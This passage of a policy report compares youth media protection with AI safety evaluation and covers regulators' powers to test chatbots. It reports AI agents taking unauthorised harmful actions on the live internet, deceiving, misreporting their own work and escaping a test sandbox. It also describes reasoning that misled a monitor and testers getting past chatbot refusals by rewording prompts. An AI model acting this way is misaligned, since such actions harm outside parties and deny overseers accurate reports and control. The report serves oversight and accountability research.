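Throughout, the model described the environment as a simulation in its written reasoning. Anthropic at first largely accepted this and called the first three incidents, which it had disclosed in July, closer to operational failures. Its researchers then reran Mythos 5 from various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and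 recklessness, and says it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from what the model wrote.

Anthropic could find the incidents because it had the transcripts, which record what the models wrote and did. It found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth, from January, while assembling material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. Someone testing the public version of Claude would almost certainly have missed the problem, because the models in these exercises ran without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic later applied those safeguards to the three incidents it had studied in depth and found that they would have blocked all three.

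Access alone was not enough, however. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe, because the company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. Once its researchers built one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Five runs would almost certainly have exposed the problem if anyone had thought of the scenario earlier. This is a good reason to involve more than one group of testers, since outsiders may think of different scenarios.

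Monitoring the model's reasoning would not have solved the problem either. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because repeated claims of a simulation in the model's reasoning misled it. When researchers showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half.

An outside body, the UK AI Security Institute, did find similar behaviour. On 4 August the institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model was again running without cyber safeguards, but this time the testers had deliberately given it internet access. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the institute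 documented 19 unsanctioned actions, two of them by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The 19 actions included attempts to create false online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. These results show that outsiders can find such problems if they have the right version of the model and can watch what it does.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the press that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its original task without checking back for directions (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) adds that the model could fail to accurately report what it had done. This combination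 is especially troubling in an agent, because a user who relies on the agent's own report would not learn that it had exceeded its instructions.

OpenAI's own researchers, who had the necessary access, raised concerns during internal testing about a model the company then shelved, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The public heard of the concerns through the Wall Street Journal. A youth protection office that monitors services on the market would not have examined the model, because it was not on the market. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but OpenAI had set that bar itself, and a competitor with a lower one might have released a similar model.

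The case of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, suggests that even examination before release can come too late. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities, and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) explains that a critical model can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Such a model could do damage while its developer is still training or testing it.

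An AI model can cause harm before it is released, a risk that film censors never had to consider with films. Seetharaman (2026) reported that OpenAI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that the company paused much of its model development for two weeks. OpenAI has since introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use.

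### How evaluators look for these dangers

Dangerous-capability testing measures whether a model could help cause serious harm. To test for cyber attacks, evaluators give the model a target on an isolated network, tools such as a command line, and plenty of time. The Claude runs behind the four incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours. To test for help with biological weapons, evaluators use safer substitutes, such as questions that normally require a specialist, or trials that compare how well novices plan laboratory work with and without the model. Evaluators often remove the model's filters first to learn what a user who defeated them could obtain.

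Alignment testing examines what a model does when nobody has asked it to cause harm. Evaluators might set a task the model cannot finish honestly, leave a forbidden shortcut open, and see whether it takes the shortcut or admits failure. They can also replay ordinary work. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI did this with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and that GPT-6 Astra produced roughly half as many warnings of serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. An outsider would need OpenAI's records of those tasks to repeat the comparison.

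General-purpose AI is hard to test realistically because a model may recognize that it is in a simulation. In Anthropic's replication of the PyPI incident, two newer models took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5 had, and when they did, they had first stated that the environment was simulated. They were correct, so the result does not show how they would behave on the real internet. Testing a video platform with a fictional 14-year-old's account avoids this problem, because a recommendation system does not consider whether the child is real.

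Government institutes and specialist organisations do this work from outside, mostly by agreement with developers. METR's agreement with Anthropic runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. METR may read transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. But METR has this access because Anthropic offered it, whereas the ICO had the legal power to demand Snap's documents about My AI.

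### Five points of comparison

| | Youth media protection | Testing for dangerous capabilities and misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Harm sought | Content or design that could impair a child's development, plus some content banned for everyone | Help with weapons, intrusion into computer systems, deception, actions beyond instructions |
| Access | Usually what a user sees; for games, a complete copy | The model without its filters, records of its actions, and sometimes its internal workings |
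| Timing | Before sale for games; after publication for most online services | Before release, in some cases before internal use, and again after incidents |
| Standard of proof | Examiners' judgement of what could harm children of a given age | Success or failure rates, often compared with a threshold that the developer set |
| Legal consequence | Age limits, orders to change or remove content, fines | Usually no automatic consequence; the developer often decides |

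Game rating is closer to AI evaluation than online monitoring is in the kind of access testers have. Removing a model's filters is roughly like giving a USK tester cheat codes and saved games, because both remove obstacles that an ordinary user would meet. The comparison fails for agents because evaluators have to create the situation in which an agent might misbehave, whereas a saved game opens a scene that already exists.

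AI testing and youth media protection also resemble each other in their standards of proof. A successful break-in proves that a model has the capability, but a failed attempt may only mean that the evaluators gave it poor tools or too little time. OpenAI therefore acted once it could not rule the danger out. The USK was similarly cautious when it raised the age limit for *EA Sports FC 24*. Both fields have to act before damage is proven, so they need a defensible account of what makes it likely.

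Child-protection law and AI testing differ most in their legal consequences. A German shop has to respect the USK's age label, and a media authority can order a website to change. When the UK AI Security Institute documents unsanctioned behaviour, nothing comparable happens to the model automatically. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that American senators were negotiating a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, which could end the patchwork that ITIF complains about. Opponents of fragmented child-safety rules may have to choose between many modest laws and a single, much stronger one.

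### What is particular to children

Age limits would do little against the dangers in the two 2026 cases. Instructions for a biological weapon are no safer in the hands of a 30-year-old than a 13-year-old. If an agent enters a stranger's database, the damage does not depend on the age of the person who started the agent. The concept of developmental harm does not transfer either, because it rests on knowledge of what frightens or misleads children, and what they become attached to, at different stages. Most of the American objections also concern these parts of the law, because age limits require age checks.

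Other parts of youth protection are not inherently about children. One is a right to inspect, which lets the USK see a complete game without depending on the publisher's goodwill. An equivalent right for AI would have to cover the records of agent tasks and models in internal use, or it would miss the kind of behaviour that Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026.

A duty to answer regulators' questions is equally general. Snap handed over its risk assessments for My AI only after a formal demand. Anthropic volunteered an account of its incidents, then issued a correction that made its models look worse. Anthropic deserves credit for this, but oversight that depends on such candour will be least effective with the companies that most need it.

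With a published method, companies would know in advance how examiners will judge them, and outsiders could dispute the result. Examiners of games can publish their criteria in full at little risk, but publishing every test question for AI would let a developer train a model to pass, and some questions about weapons would help an attacker. An evaluator could publish the kinds of scenario, the number of runs and the threshold for failure, and keep the individual tasks secret. Anthropic has gone further in one case by releasing the full Mythos 5 transcript, so other researchers can check its interpretation of what the model did.

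## What tests with simulated child users can show

Outsiders can use test accounts to observe what a chatbot tells a child. This is easier than finding out what a model has done to outside systems, which Anthropic needed its own transcripts to discover about its models. Advocacy groups, journalists and German youth protection staff have run such tests repeatedly since 2025 and found serious failures. Companies object that the conversations are artificial. OpenAI said in October 2026 that one of the largest such tests did not accurately reflect how its protections for teenagers work in practice.

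A few conversations can prove that a product is capable of a particular failure. Showing how often real children encounter it requires many more conversations and, for some questions, the company's records.

### Why a scanner finds nothing in private chats

The German media authorities already have an automated tool, KIVI, for finding illegal and harmful content. The Landesanstalt für Medien NRW developed it with a Berlin software company. KIVI searches public websites and social media posts for signs of incitement to hatred, glorification of violence, banned symbols and freely accessible pornography. The authority says it can check up to 10,000 pages a day. The software flags suspicious text and images, and a staff member reviews each hit and decides whether to pursue it.

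KIVI can only scan pages that have a public address, and a private conversation with a chatbot has none. The text exists only in the child's account and on the company's servers, so a faster scanner could not reach it either.

Some material around these conversations is public. Services for character bots, the AI personalities that users create and share, display each bot's name and description. When jugendschutz.net searched these services, it found many references to the sexualisation of minors. The chatbot Grok also answers some questions in public posts on X. KIVI could in principle cover both kinds of material. But an authority has to start a conversation itself to see what a bot says to a child in private.

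### Character bots and sexual content

jugendschutz.net did this in September 2025 on three services, Character.AI, Talkie and FlowGPT. According to its report *Charakter-Bots* (2026), testers held text conversations in German and English with about 60 public bots. In some they played adults talking to bots that presented themselves as minors, and in others they played minors talking to adult characters. They also created private bots of their own to see what the filters would allow.

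Some bots rejected sexual remarks, and Character.AI sometimes refused to send a message at all. But with subtler wording or more patience, the testers obtained sexualised conversations involving minors on all three services. Some adult characters continued even after the user had repeatedly given an age under 18. The services made this easier by letting users choose among alternative answers, up to 30 on Character.AI. These alternatives repeatedly contained material that the filter had kept out of the first answer, so an examiner who read only first answers would have missed it.

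None of the services checked users' ages. Google Play rated Character.AI for ages 12 and up, while Apple's store rated it 18+. This difference supports the doubts about age labels based on a questionnaire.

jugendschutz.net does not give the share of the 60 bots that failed. Two American advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, did count failures in a 2025 study of Character.AI. Adults using accounts registered to children spent 50 hours talking to 50 bots and logged 669 harmful interactions, or about 13 an hour. The largest category was grooming and sexual exploitation. This is strong evidence that the failures were not freak events. But the hourly figure depends on which bots the testers picked and how they steered the conversations, so it does not estimate what an average teenager would have encountered.

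### Violence and extremism

In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN tested whether ten popular chatbots would help a teenager plan an attack. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that the researchers created accounts for two simulated 13-year-olds, one in the United States and one in Ireland. They ran 18 scenarios about school shootings, political assassinations and attacks on places of worship, and collected 720 responses.

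Kaun (2026) says in a presentation for CCDH that eight of the ten chatbots gave help in more than half of the tests. Perplexity and Meta AI did so in nearly every one. Anthropic's Claude performed best and refused once it detected violent intent. The comparison matters more than any single score, because a company can hardly argue that better behaviour is technically impossible when a competitor's product already behaves better.

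jugendschutz.net made a similar comparison in its report *Grok* (2026), on extremist content from xAI's chatbot. Its testers posed as teenagers looking for ways to bully classmates in a group chat. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini refused. Grok complied, then offered to make the messages more extreme, and within a few steps was producing descriptions of sexual violence and murder. The testers reproduced this in three runs.

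They also repeated requests from the summer of 2025. In June, a request for a picture of a man in SS uniform had produced no banned symbols, but in January 2026 the same request produced a swastika. Grok had refused in August to provide posts denying the Holocaust, but now it returned a list of 20. People outside xAI could learn that the restrictions had loosened only by repeating the same requests.

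### The dispute over ChatGPT for Teens

ChatGPT has had more tests of this kind than most products. For its 2025 report *Fake friend*, CCDH invented three 13-year-olds with problems involving self-harm, eating, and drugs or alcohol. According to Altiorem's summary of the study, each persona had 20 prompts and the conversations lasted up to two hours. When ChatGPT refused a prompt, giving a harmless-sounding reason for asking could get it to answer. The researchers then sent each of the 60 prompts through the API 20 times and judged 638 of the 1,200 responses (53%) harmful.

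On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, filters and features that it turns on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) compares ChatGPT before and after the launch. Its testers sent prompts in July and early August and sent the same ones again between 25 August and 28 September, using more than 4,000 prompts in total.

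The main part of the test was 390 prompts about mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline. The testers then recorded what was in the answers on 13-year-olds' accounts.

| Content of the answer to these 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Names a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
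| Refers the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gives any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encourages talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Uses urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

ChatGPT also did well in refusing sexual roleplay, generally giving no instructions for self-harm, and often giving advice that the clinical reviewers considered sound. After the launch, its answers were about half as long but harder to read, with the reading level rising from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade. Nearly every answer to a crisis prompt before the launch contained a question, often one that checked whether the teenager was safe, but only 13% did afterwards.

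In a separate test of the alerts that OpenAI sends to parents, the testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account and explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour at a time. They received no alerts, compared with four in the longer programme of tests, which ran for weeks. Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history and not on how serious a message is.

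OpenAI disputes much of this. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes the company as saying that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. OpenAI told Common Sense Media that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Common Sense Media found that some of its accounts had been linked for less time and others for longer, and it stood by its interpretation.

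That reply is only partly convincing. The accounts that sent no alerts despite being linked for more than three hours are real evidence against OpenAI, but Common Sense Media does not say how many there were. The accounts that produced alerts had been in use for weeks, so the test cannot show whether their long history or their long-established link made the difference. Still, a parent who links an account in the afternoon would reasonably expect alerts to work that evening, and OpenAI's help page did not mention the delay until the test drew attention to it. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* notes that the Family Online Safety Institute had already found delayed enforcement with a simulated teenager's account in November 2025.

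Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, reports three further disagreements:

- **Homework.** During the Study Hours that a parent sets, ChatGPT is supposed to tutor instead of supplying answers. The testers escaped this by deleting a short prefix from the message. OpenAI says it made the feature flexible on purpose.
- **Age.** Testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, with many signs that the user was a child. ChatGPT acknowledged that the user was 13 but never switched on the teenage version. OpenAI says its age estimate can take up to two weeks.
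- **Hotlines.** OpenAI says its larger-scale data shows that under-18s saw more hotline resources during the period of the study.

Both sides agree about what happens with homework but disagree about what a parental control should do, so more testing would not help. On age, a seven-day test cannot refute a claim about two weeks. But Fowler (2026), writing from Common Sense Media's side in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reasonably objects that seven days is a long time for a child to use the adult version. That delay also fits poorly with OpenAI's promise in *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) to default to the under-18 version when unsure of a user's age. OpenAI says that users get some added protection while they wait, which testers could check. The disagreement about hotlines is the most important of the three, because OpenAI has data that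 the testers lack.

### Paired accounts on TikTok

Testers of social media have automated more of their work. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) examined whether TikTok targets advertising at minors. The DSA forbids this when a platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. They used three pairs of automated accounts. In each pair, one account simulated a minor and the other an adult, with the same interests, gender and location, over the same ten days.

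The accounts collected 7,095 recommended videos. AI models that can interpret video sorted them into advertisements that TikTok was paid to promote, commercial videos that the creator had labelled, unlabelled commercial videos, and everything else. The researchers then compared the topic of each advertisement with the simulated user's interests.

TikTok showed the simulated minors few paid advertisements, and those were not matched to their interests. The other commercial videos were, and the match was five to eight times stronger than for the paid advertisements shown to adults. It was strongest for unlabelled videos. TikTok appears to have complied with the law as written, which covers only advertising that the platform itself is paid to promote, but children still received commercial content chosen for them.

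Because the accounts are paired, a difference within a pair is unlikely to come from the season, the country or the user's hobbies. The study's main weakness is that it has only three simulated minors. Although it includes thousands of videos, an oddity in one account could affect hundreds of observations.

### What the companies changed

*Ai chatbots investigation help teens plan violence* (2026), a copy of an article from The Verge, gives the companies' responses to the CCDH and CNN investigation. The table lists these responses together with the changes that followed the other tests.

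| Test | What the company did afterwards |
|---|---|
| Character bots | Character.AI raised the minimum age for chats with bots to 18 before jugendschutz.net published; *Charakter-Bots* records no comparable change at Talkie or FlowGPT |
| Planning of attacks | Meta reported an unspecified fix, Microsoft new safety features in Copilot, and Google and OpenAI new models; Character.AI pointed to its disclaimers |
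| Grok and extremism | *Grok* records looser restrictions than in 2025 and no correction by xAI |
| ChatGPT, 2025 | OpenAI said it was developing better detection of distress, according to Education Week (2025), and introduced parental controls in September |
| ChatGPT for Teens | OpenAI added the linking delay to its help page and defended the design of Study Hours |
| TikTok advertising | The audit records no change; its recommendations are for legislators |

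The tests were rarely the only pressure on companies. Character.AI and OpenAI were also facing lawsuits from bereaved parents. People also can't learn much about a new model's safety from its announcement until somebody repeats the test. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a new approach to safety, and CCDH tested it with prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. According to Kaun, 53% of the answers were harmful, compared with 43% for the older model.

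### How many conversations are enough?

A small test can easily miss a rare fault. If a chatbot fails in a proportion *p* of conversations, independently each time, the chance that *n* tests show no failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At a failure rate of 1%, 50 tests miss the fault about 60% of the time, and testers need about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The same formula gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate when *n* tests produce no failures. The bound is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A higher failure rate would produce at least one failure in *n* tests more than 95% of the time.

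| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures per million conversations at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | About 6% | 60,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Small tests are therefore much better at showing that a product is unsafe than at showing that it is safe. CCDH and CNN's 72 responses per chatbot are enough to show that a chatbot that helped in nearly every case has a serious problem. But a chatbot that refused all 72 times could still fail in about 4% of such conversations.

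Common Sense Media's 13 accounts produced no alerts, but some of them were not eligible for alerts. If all 13 had been eligible, the true alert rate for such conversations would probably be no higher than about 20%, which would be damning for a safety feature.

Comparisons need large samples too. If the 201 answers in each period are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the ten-point fall in hotline referrals runs from about one point to 19. The three-point fall in resources of any kind could easily be due to chance. The result for depression is much harder to attribute to chance, because the share of answers that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3%.

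CCDH's 1,200 API responses came from 60 prompts, and answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information than 1,200 independent responses would. With *m* runs per prompt and a correlation of ρ between them, the effective sample size is the total number of responses divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. If ρ were 0.5, the 1,200 responses would provide about as much information as 114 independent ones, and the margin of error around 53% would grow from three percentage points to nine. Running each prompt many times is still worthwhile because it reveals rare answers, but for the same money, new prompts usually reveal more about the product as a whole.

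### Scripts, actors and long conversations

None of these formulas corrects for an unrealistic conversation. Adults usually write the child's side, and they may disclose too much too early or persist where a child would give up. According to *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, Common Sense Media's researchers draw on real conversations between children and consult child development specialists. Some researchers who study social media recruit real users instead. It would be unethical to ask a distressed 13-year-old to test a chatbot, but families could donate past conversations.

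Testers also choose prompts that are likely to expose a fault. This is sensible, but a 53% failure rate in a test does not mean a 53% failure rate in ordinary use. KORA's *We evaluated the AI apps kids use* describes a test that tried to start from everyday chats. The testers used 11 apps as a 10- or 15-year-old would, with the default settings, and gave 47% of 1,144 conversations a failing grade. Ten of the apps recorded a child's full name, address and school routine without any warning.

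Another remedy is to include prompts that should not trigger a safeguard. Common Sense Media sent 30 prompts about ADHD that did not call for a crisis resource, and ChatGPT offered one in response to 27 of them. A chatbot that recommended a hotline to everyone, including a child who only wanted help concentrating in class, would get a perfect score on a test made up entirely of emergencies.

Long conversations are harder to test. Common Sense Media (2025), like the experts at the BzKJ's meeting, found that chatbots miss signs of a crisis when they are spread over several messages. In CCDH's conversations with ChatGPT, the first harmful answer came after two minutes for two of the three personas, but some of the worst came after more than an hour. Long tests are expensive, because 300 one-hour conversations would take one tester seven or eight working weeks and cover only one type of risk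 in one product. A second AI model could play the child at far lower cost, provided that specialists check whether it still sounds like a child.

### Memory, updates and special treatment

A chatbot with memory may answer the same message differently on a new account and an old one. Common Sense Media tested both kinds of account and found that alerts differed between them. But hardly any real child has a history like that of its older accounts. Before the launch, the testers sent 990 prompts covering 13 clinical conditions from a single account with memory switched on, so earlier prompts may have influenced later answers. It would be slower but more realistic to give each persona its own account and send weeks of ordinary homework questions before the first sign of trouble.

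Repeating identical prompts can reveal an unannounced update, as with Grok, but not what the company changed. Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the new teenage settings may not be responsible for the drop in referrals. The TikTok study suggests that testers could have helped distinguish these explanations by also sending the same prompts from adult accounts in both periods. A drop on both kinds of account would have pointed to the model, and a drop only on the teenagers' accounts to the new settings.

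A product may also treat test accounts differently from real ones, even if no one intended it to. OpenAI's linking delay, for example, affected new accounts, which testers tend to use. Testers can reduce this risk by varying their accounts. Common Sense Media used free and paid accounts, with and without a linked parent, although all were in the San Francisco Bay Area. CCDH and CNN used accounts in two countries.

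Deliberate special treatment of test accounts is harder to rule out. Common Sense Media formally asks a company for information before it starts testing and shares its findings before publication. This is fair to the company and catches factual errors, such as the one about linking, but the company also learns that testers are coming. A tester could keep some accounts secret and compare their results with those of the accounts the company knows about.

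### When graders disagree

Careful reviewers may disagree about whether an answer is harmful, for example when it mixes sympathy with bad advice. At least three experts reviewed each mental health prompt in Common Sense Media's test, but the organization did not calculate how often its graders agreed.

The percentage of answers on which two graders agree can be misleading because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two graders each pass 85% of answers and agree on 90% of them. By chance alone, they would both pass 72.25% and both fail 2.25%, for 74.5% agreement. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, divides the graders' improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible. Here it is (90 − 74.5) / (100 − 74.5), or about 0.61, which is respectable, but the graders still disagree on 10% of answers.

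Testers can avoid disagreement over grading by counting things that anyone can see, such as whether an answer names a hotline. Common Sense Media did this for its main comparison, so its figures are easy to check. But such a count may miss what matters, since an answer that urges a teenager with heart symptoms to tell a parent and see a doctor may be excellent without naming a hotline. It is probably best to publish the simple counts, the experts' judgements and the conversations themselves, so that others can grade the conversations again.

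CCDH reported in 2025 that 53% of answers in its API test were harmful, whereas Kaun gives 43% for the same study. The two figures may come from different sets of prompts or runs, and publishing the underlying data would let readers check.

### What would settle the dispute

Common Sense Media found fewer hotline referrals after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, but OpenAI says teenagers saw more. Both can be right, because OpenAI may be counting total referrals, which would rise if more teenagers raised these subjects, or counting hotline banners that appear outside the text of an answer.

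The mix of subjects could also reverse the result. In Common Sense Media's test, the share of answers naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. If 60% of the relevant messages from real teenagers concerned substance use and 40% concerned depression, the overall share would have risen from about 28% to 36%, at the same rates for each subject as in the test. Outsiders can't know the real mix, which OpenAI has not published.

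A joint test could resolve most of this:

1. The testers and the company agree in advance on what counts as a referral, an alert and a failure. An independent group writes the prompts and keeps them secret.
2. The testers run the prompts every month on new and old accounts of teenagers and adults, and record the time of each message.
3. The company then hands over its records for those accounts. They would show which version of the model answered, what age the system had estimated, whether a filter detected a crisis, and when an alert went out.
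4. The company also gives its referral rates for real teenagers, separately for each subject and with the number of conversations behind them.
5. Independent graders check a random sample of real conversations, from which the company has removed names and other identifying details, by the same rules as the test conversations.

About 310 conversations in each sample would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 33% and 23%. If the rates for each subject were similar in the test and in real use, OpenAI could no longer dismiss the test as unrealistic. Any subjects where the rates differed would show the testers which of their prompts to change.

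Records from the test accounts would be the easiest to share, because no real child wrote the messages. They would also show whether the alerts failed because the accounts were too new, because the system did not detect a crisis, or because it detected one but sent no alert. Real conversations need much stronger privacy protection, and a company may refuse to provide them unless an authority can legally demand them.

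## What authorities can compel, and who may lawfully test

OpenAI has the data that could settle its dispute with Common Sense Media over crisis hotlines, but no law requires it to share them with a campaign group. The deepest testing of AI models, such as the work of METR and the UK AI Security Institute, also depends on developers' voluntary cooperation.

Supporters of voluntary access can point to the unsanctioned actions the institute documented, since no regulator is known to have learned as much about a model by compulsion. A company may also be more open with testers who cannot fine it. Critics answer that a company can stop cooperating as soon as the results look bad, and that some companies, like Snap in the My AI case, hand over documents only after a formal demand.

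The table lists the main legal powers, roughly from the least to the most intrusive.

| Power | What the authority can get | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Notice from Australia's eSafety Commissioner | Written answers | Four AI companion companies, October 2025 |
| Order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Written answers under oath | Seven companies with chatbots, September 2025 |
| ICO assessment notice | Inspection of premises, documents and equipment; interviews | Three credit reference agencies, 2018; no chatbot case known |
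| Expert report for Ofcom or the ICO | An outside expert's findings, at the company's expense | No chatbot case known |
| Ofcom notice under section 100 | Test results, or a live view of the system | No test of a chatbot known |
| Evaluation under the EU's AI Act | Access to the model, including source code | None known; available since August 2026 |

### Questions a company must answer

Germany's JMStV requires online providers to tell the KJM about their services and youth protection measures, and to give it free access for checks on request. Providers may not block supervisors' access. Campaign groups have no such protection, so a company can close a tester's account at any time.

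In 2025, the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, sent notices to Character.AI's parent company and the makers of Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. Each had to explain how it was meeting the government's Basic Online Safety Expectations, including how it protected children from sexual conversations and encouragement of self-harm. A company that does not answer risks a penalty of up to A$825,000 a day. However, the expectations are not enforceable, so under this power the regulator can penalise a company for not answering but not for weak protections that it honestly reports. Binding industry codes, which have covered companion chatbots since March 2026, fill part of that gap.

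The FTC sent its orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. It asked how the companies test for harm to children before and after release, how they approve characters, how they profit from engagement and what they do with users' conversations.

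Such studies can take years. The FTC ordered social media and video companies to answer similar questions in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

Written answers also give only the company's account of its product. If the company never tested its chatbot in long conversations, a truthful answer will reveal that, but not how the chatbot behaves in them.

### Documents and inspections

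An ICO assessment notice under the Data Protection Act 2018 goes further, allowing ICO staff to enter a company's premises, examine documents and equipment, interview employees and watch the company process personal data. Conversations with a chatbot usually involve personal data, so the ICO could in principle have observed My AI in operation, but it relied on documents and a hearing. An inspection would have been harder to arrange if the relevant servers and engineers were outside Britain.

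When a child has died, the *Online Safety Act 2023* lets Ofcom demand information for a coroner about what the child saw on a service, how the service's algorithms brought it to them and how the child responded. Ofcom's *Online Safety Information Gathering Guidance* mentions its recent experience of using this power. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications adopted updated Online Safety Information Powers Guidance* reports that Ofcom can now also order a service to preserve a dead child's data. These powers could help establish what a chatbot told a child before a suicide, but only if the Act covers that chatbot.

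Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the Commission can order very large platforms and search engines to explain their algorithms and give access to them. In January 2025, it demanded internal documents about X's recommendation system and access to some of X's technical interfaces.

### Reports by an outside expert

A regulator may have the right to inspect a system but lack the staff to understand it. Section 104 of the Online Safety Act lets Ofcom bring in an expert, called a "skilled person". Ofcom can appoint this person itself or require the company to appoint someone Ofcom has nominated or approved. The company pays for the expert's work on the questions Ofcom sets.

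The company must give the expert all the help the expert reasonably needs, and so must its current and former staff, its relevant contractors and other internet companies. For a chatbot, that could mean engineers explaining which filter failed and a model supplier providing its logs.

Ofcom can order such a report only if it considers the report necessary to investigate a possible breach or to understand the risk of one. In the second case, the company must already appear to be at risk of breaking its duties.

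The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave the ICO a similar power. Through an assessment notice, it can require a company to commission a report from an expert the ICO approves. British financial regulators have used similar reports, known as skilled persons' reports, for years. The model would suit AI because few regulators can afford a large testing laboratory, though a small developer might struggle to pay for the work.

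### Watching a system at work

Section 100 of the Online Safety Act gives Ofcom its most useful power for testing. Ofcom can require a company to generate information that does not yet exist, and its *Online Safety Information Gathering Guidance* interprets this as including a power to order tests. Ofcom can also require the company to let an authorised person watch the system or the test remotely in real time.

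Following that guidance, a test of how a chatbot responds to hints of self-harm might go like this:

1. Ofcom usually sends the company a draft notice and discusses the terms of the test. It can skip the draft, for example if it fears that the company would destroy documents.
2. Ofcom supplies the test messages or tells the company how to assemble them. It could write 3,000 messages and keep them behind a password until the test.
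3. The company runs the test, normally on a separate test server. Ofcom expects to use the live service only in exceptional cases, because a test could slow it down for users.
4. If Ofcom wants to watch, it must give at least seven days' notice. According to Bristows' *Ofcom finalises guidance on its OSA information gathering powers*, ordinary screen sharing in a video call should generally be enough.
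5. The company sends Ofcom the results, in most cases as totals, averages or percentages. Ofcom can order the same test again later to see whether a repair has worked.

Ofcom could, for example, ask for the percentage of messages the crisis filter had detected, as well as the answers a child would see. Common Sense Media could not have obtained that percentage from outside.

Some of Ofcom's usual practices would weaken a test of a chatbot. Showing the company a draft of the request gives it time to prepare. A test server may run a different version of the model, or lack the memory and account history that affect a real child's conversation. Results reported as percentages can hide one appalling answer among thousands of good ones. The Act does not require most of these practices, so Ofcom could ask for full transcripts from the live service if it could show that the request was proportionate.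 Ofcom does not expect to order continuous tests, although they would be the best way to catch a fault introduced by an update.

A company that provides a regulated service commits an offence if it knowingly or recklessly gives Ofcom false information in response to a notice. Ofcom can also require the company to name a senior manager responsible for complying with the notice.

### The AI Act's power to evaluate models

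Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models under Article 92 of the AI Act. This is the closest European equivalent of a legal right to do what METR and the AI Security Institute do by agreement. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

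The European Commission must consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states, before it evaluates a model. It can evaluate a model if it suspects a breach of the EU AI Act and the documents it has requested are insufficient. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. A request for access must give the legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

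The first ground allows evaluation only after paperwork has failed, which sensibly limits the burden on companies. But documents can be complete and still wrong about a model's behaviour, just as Anthropic was initially wrong about its own incidents, so the second ground matters more for safety.

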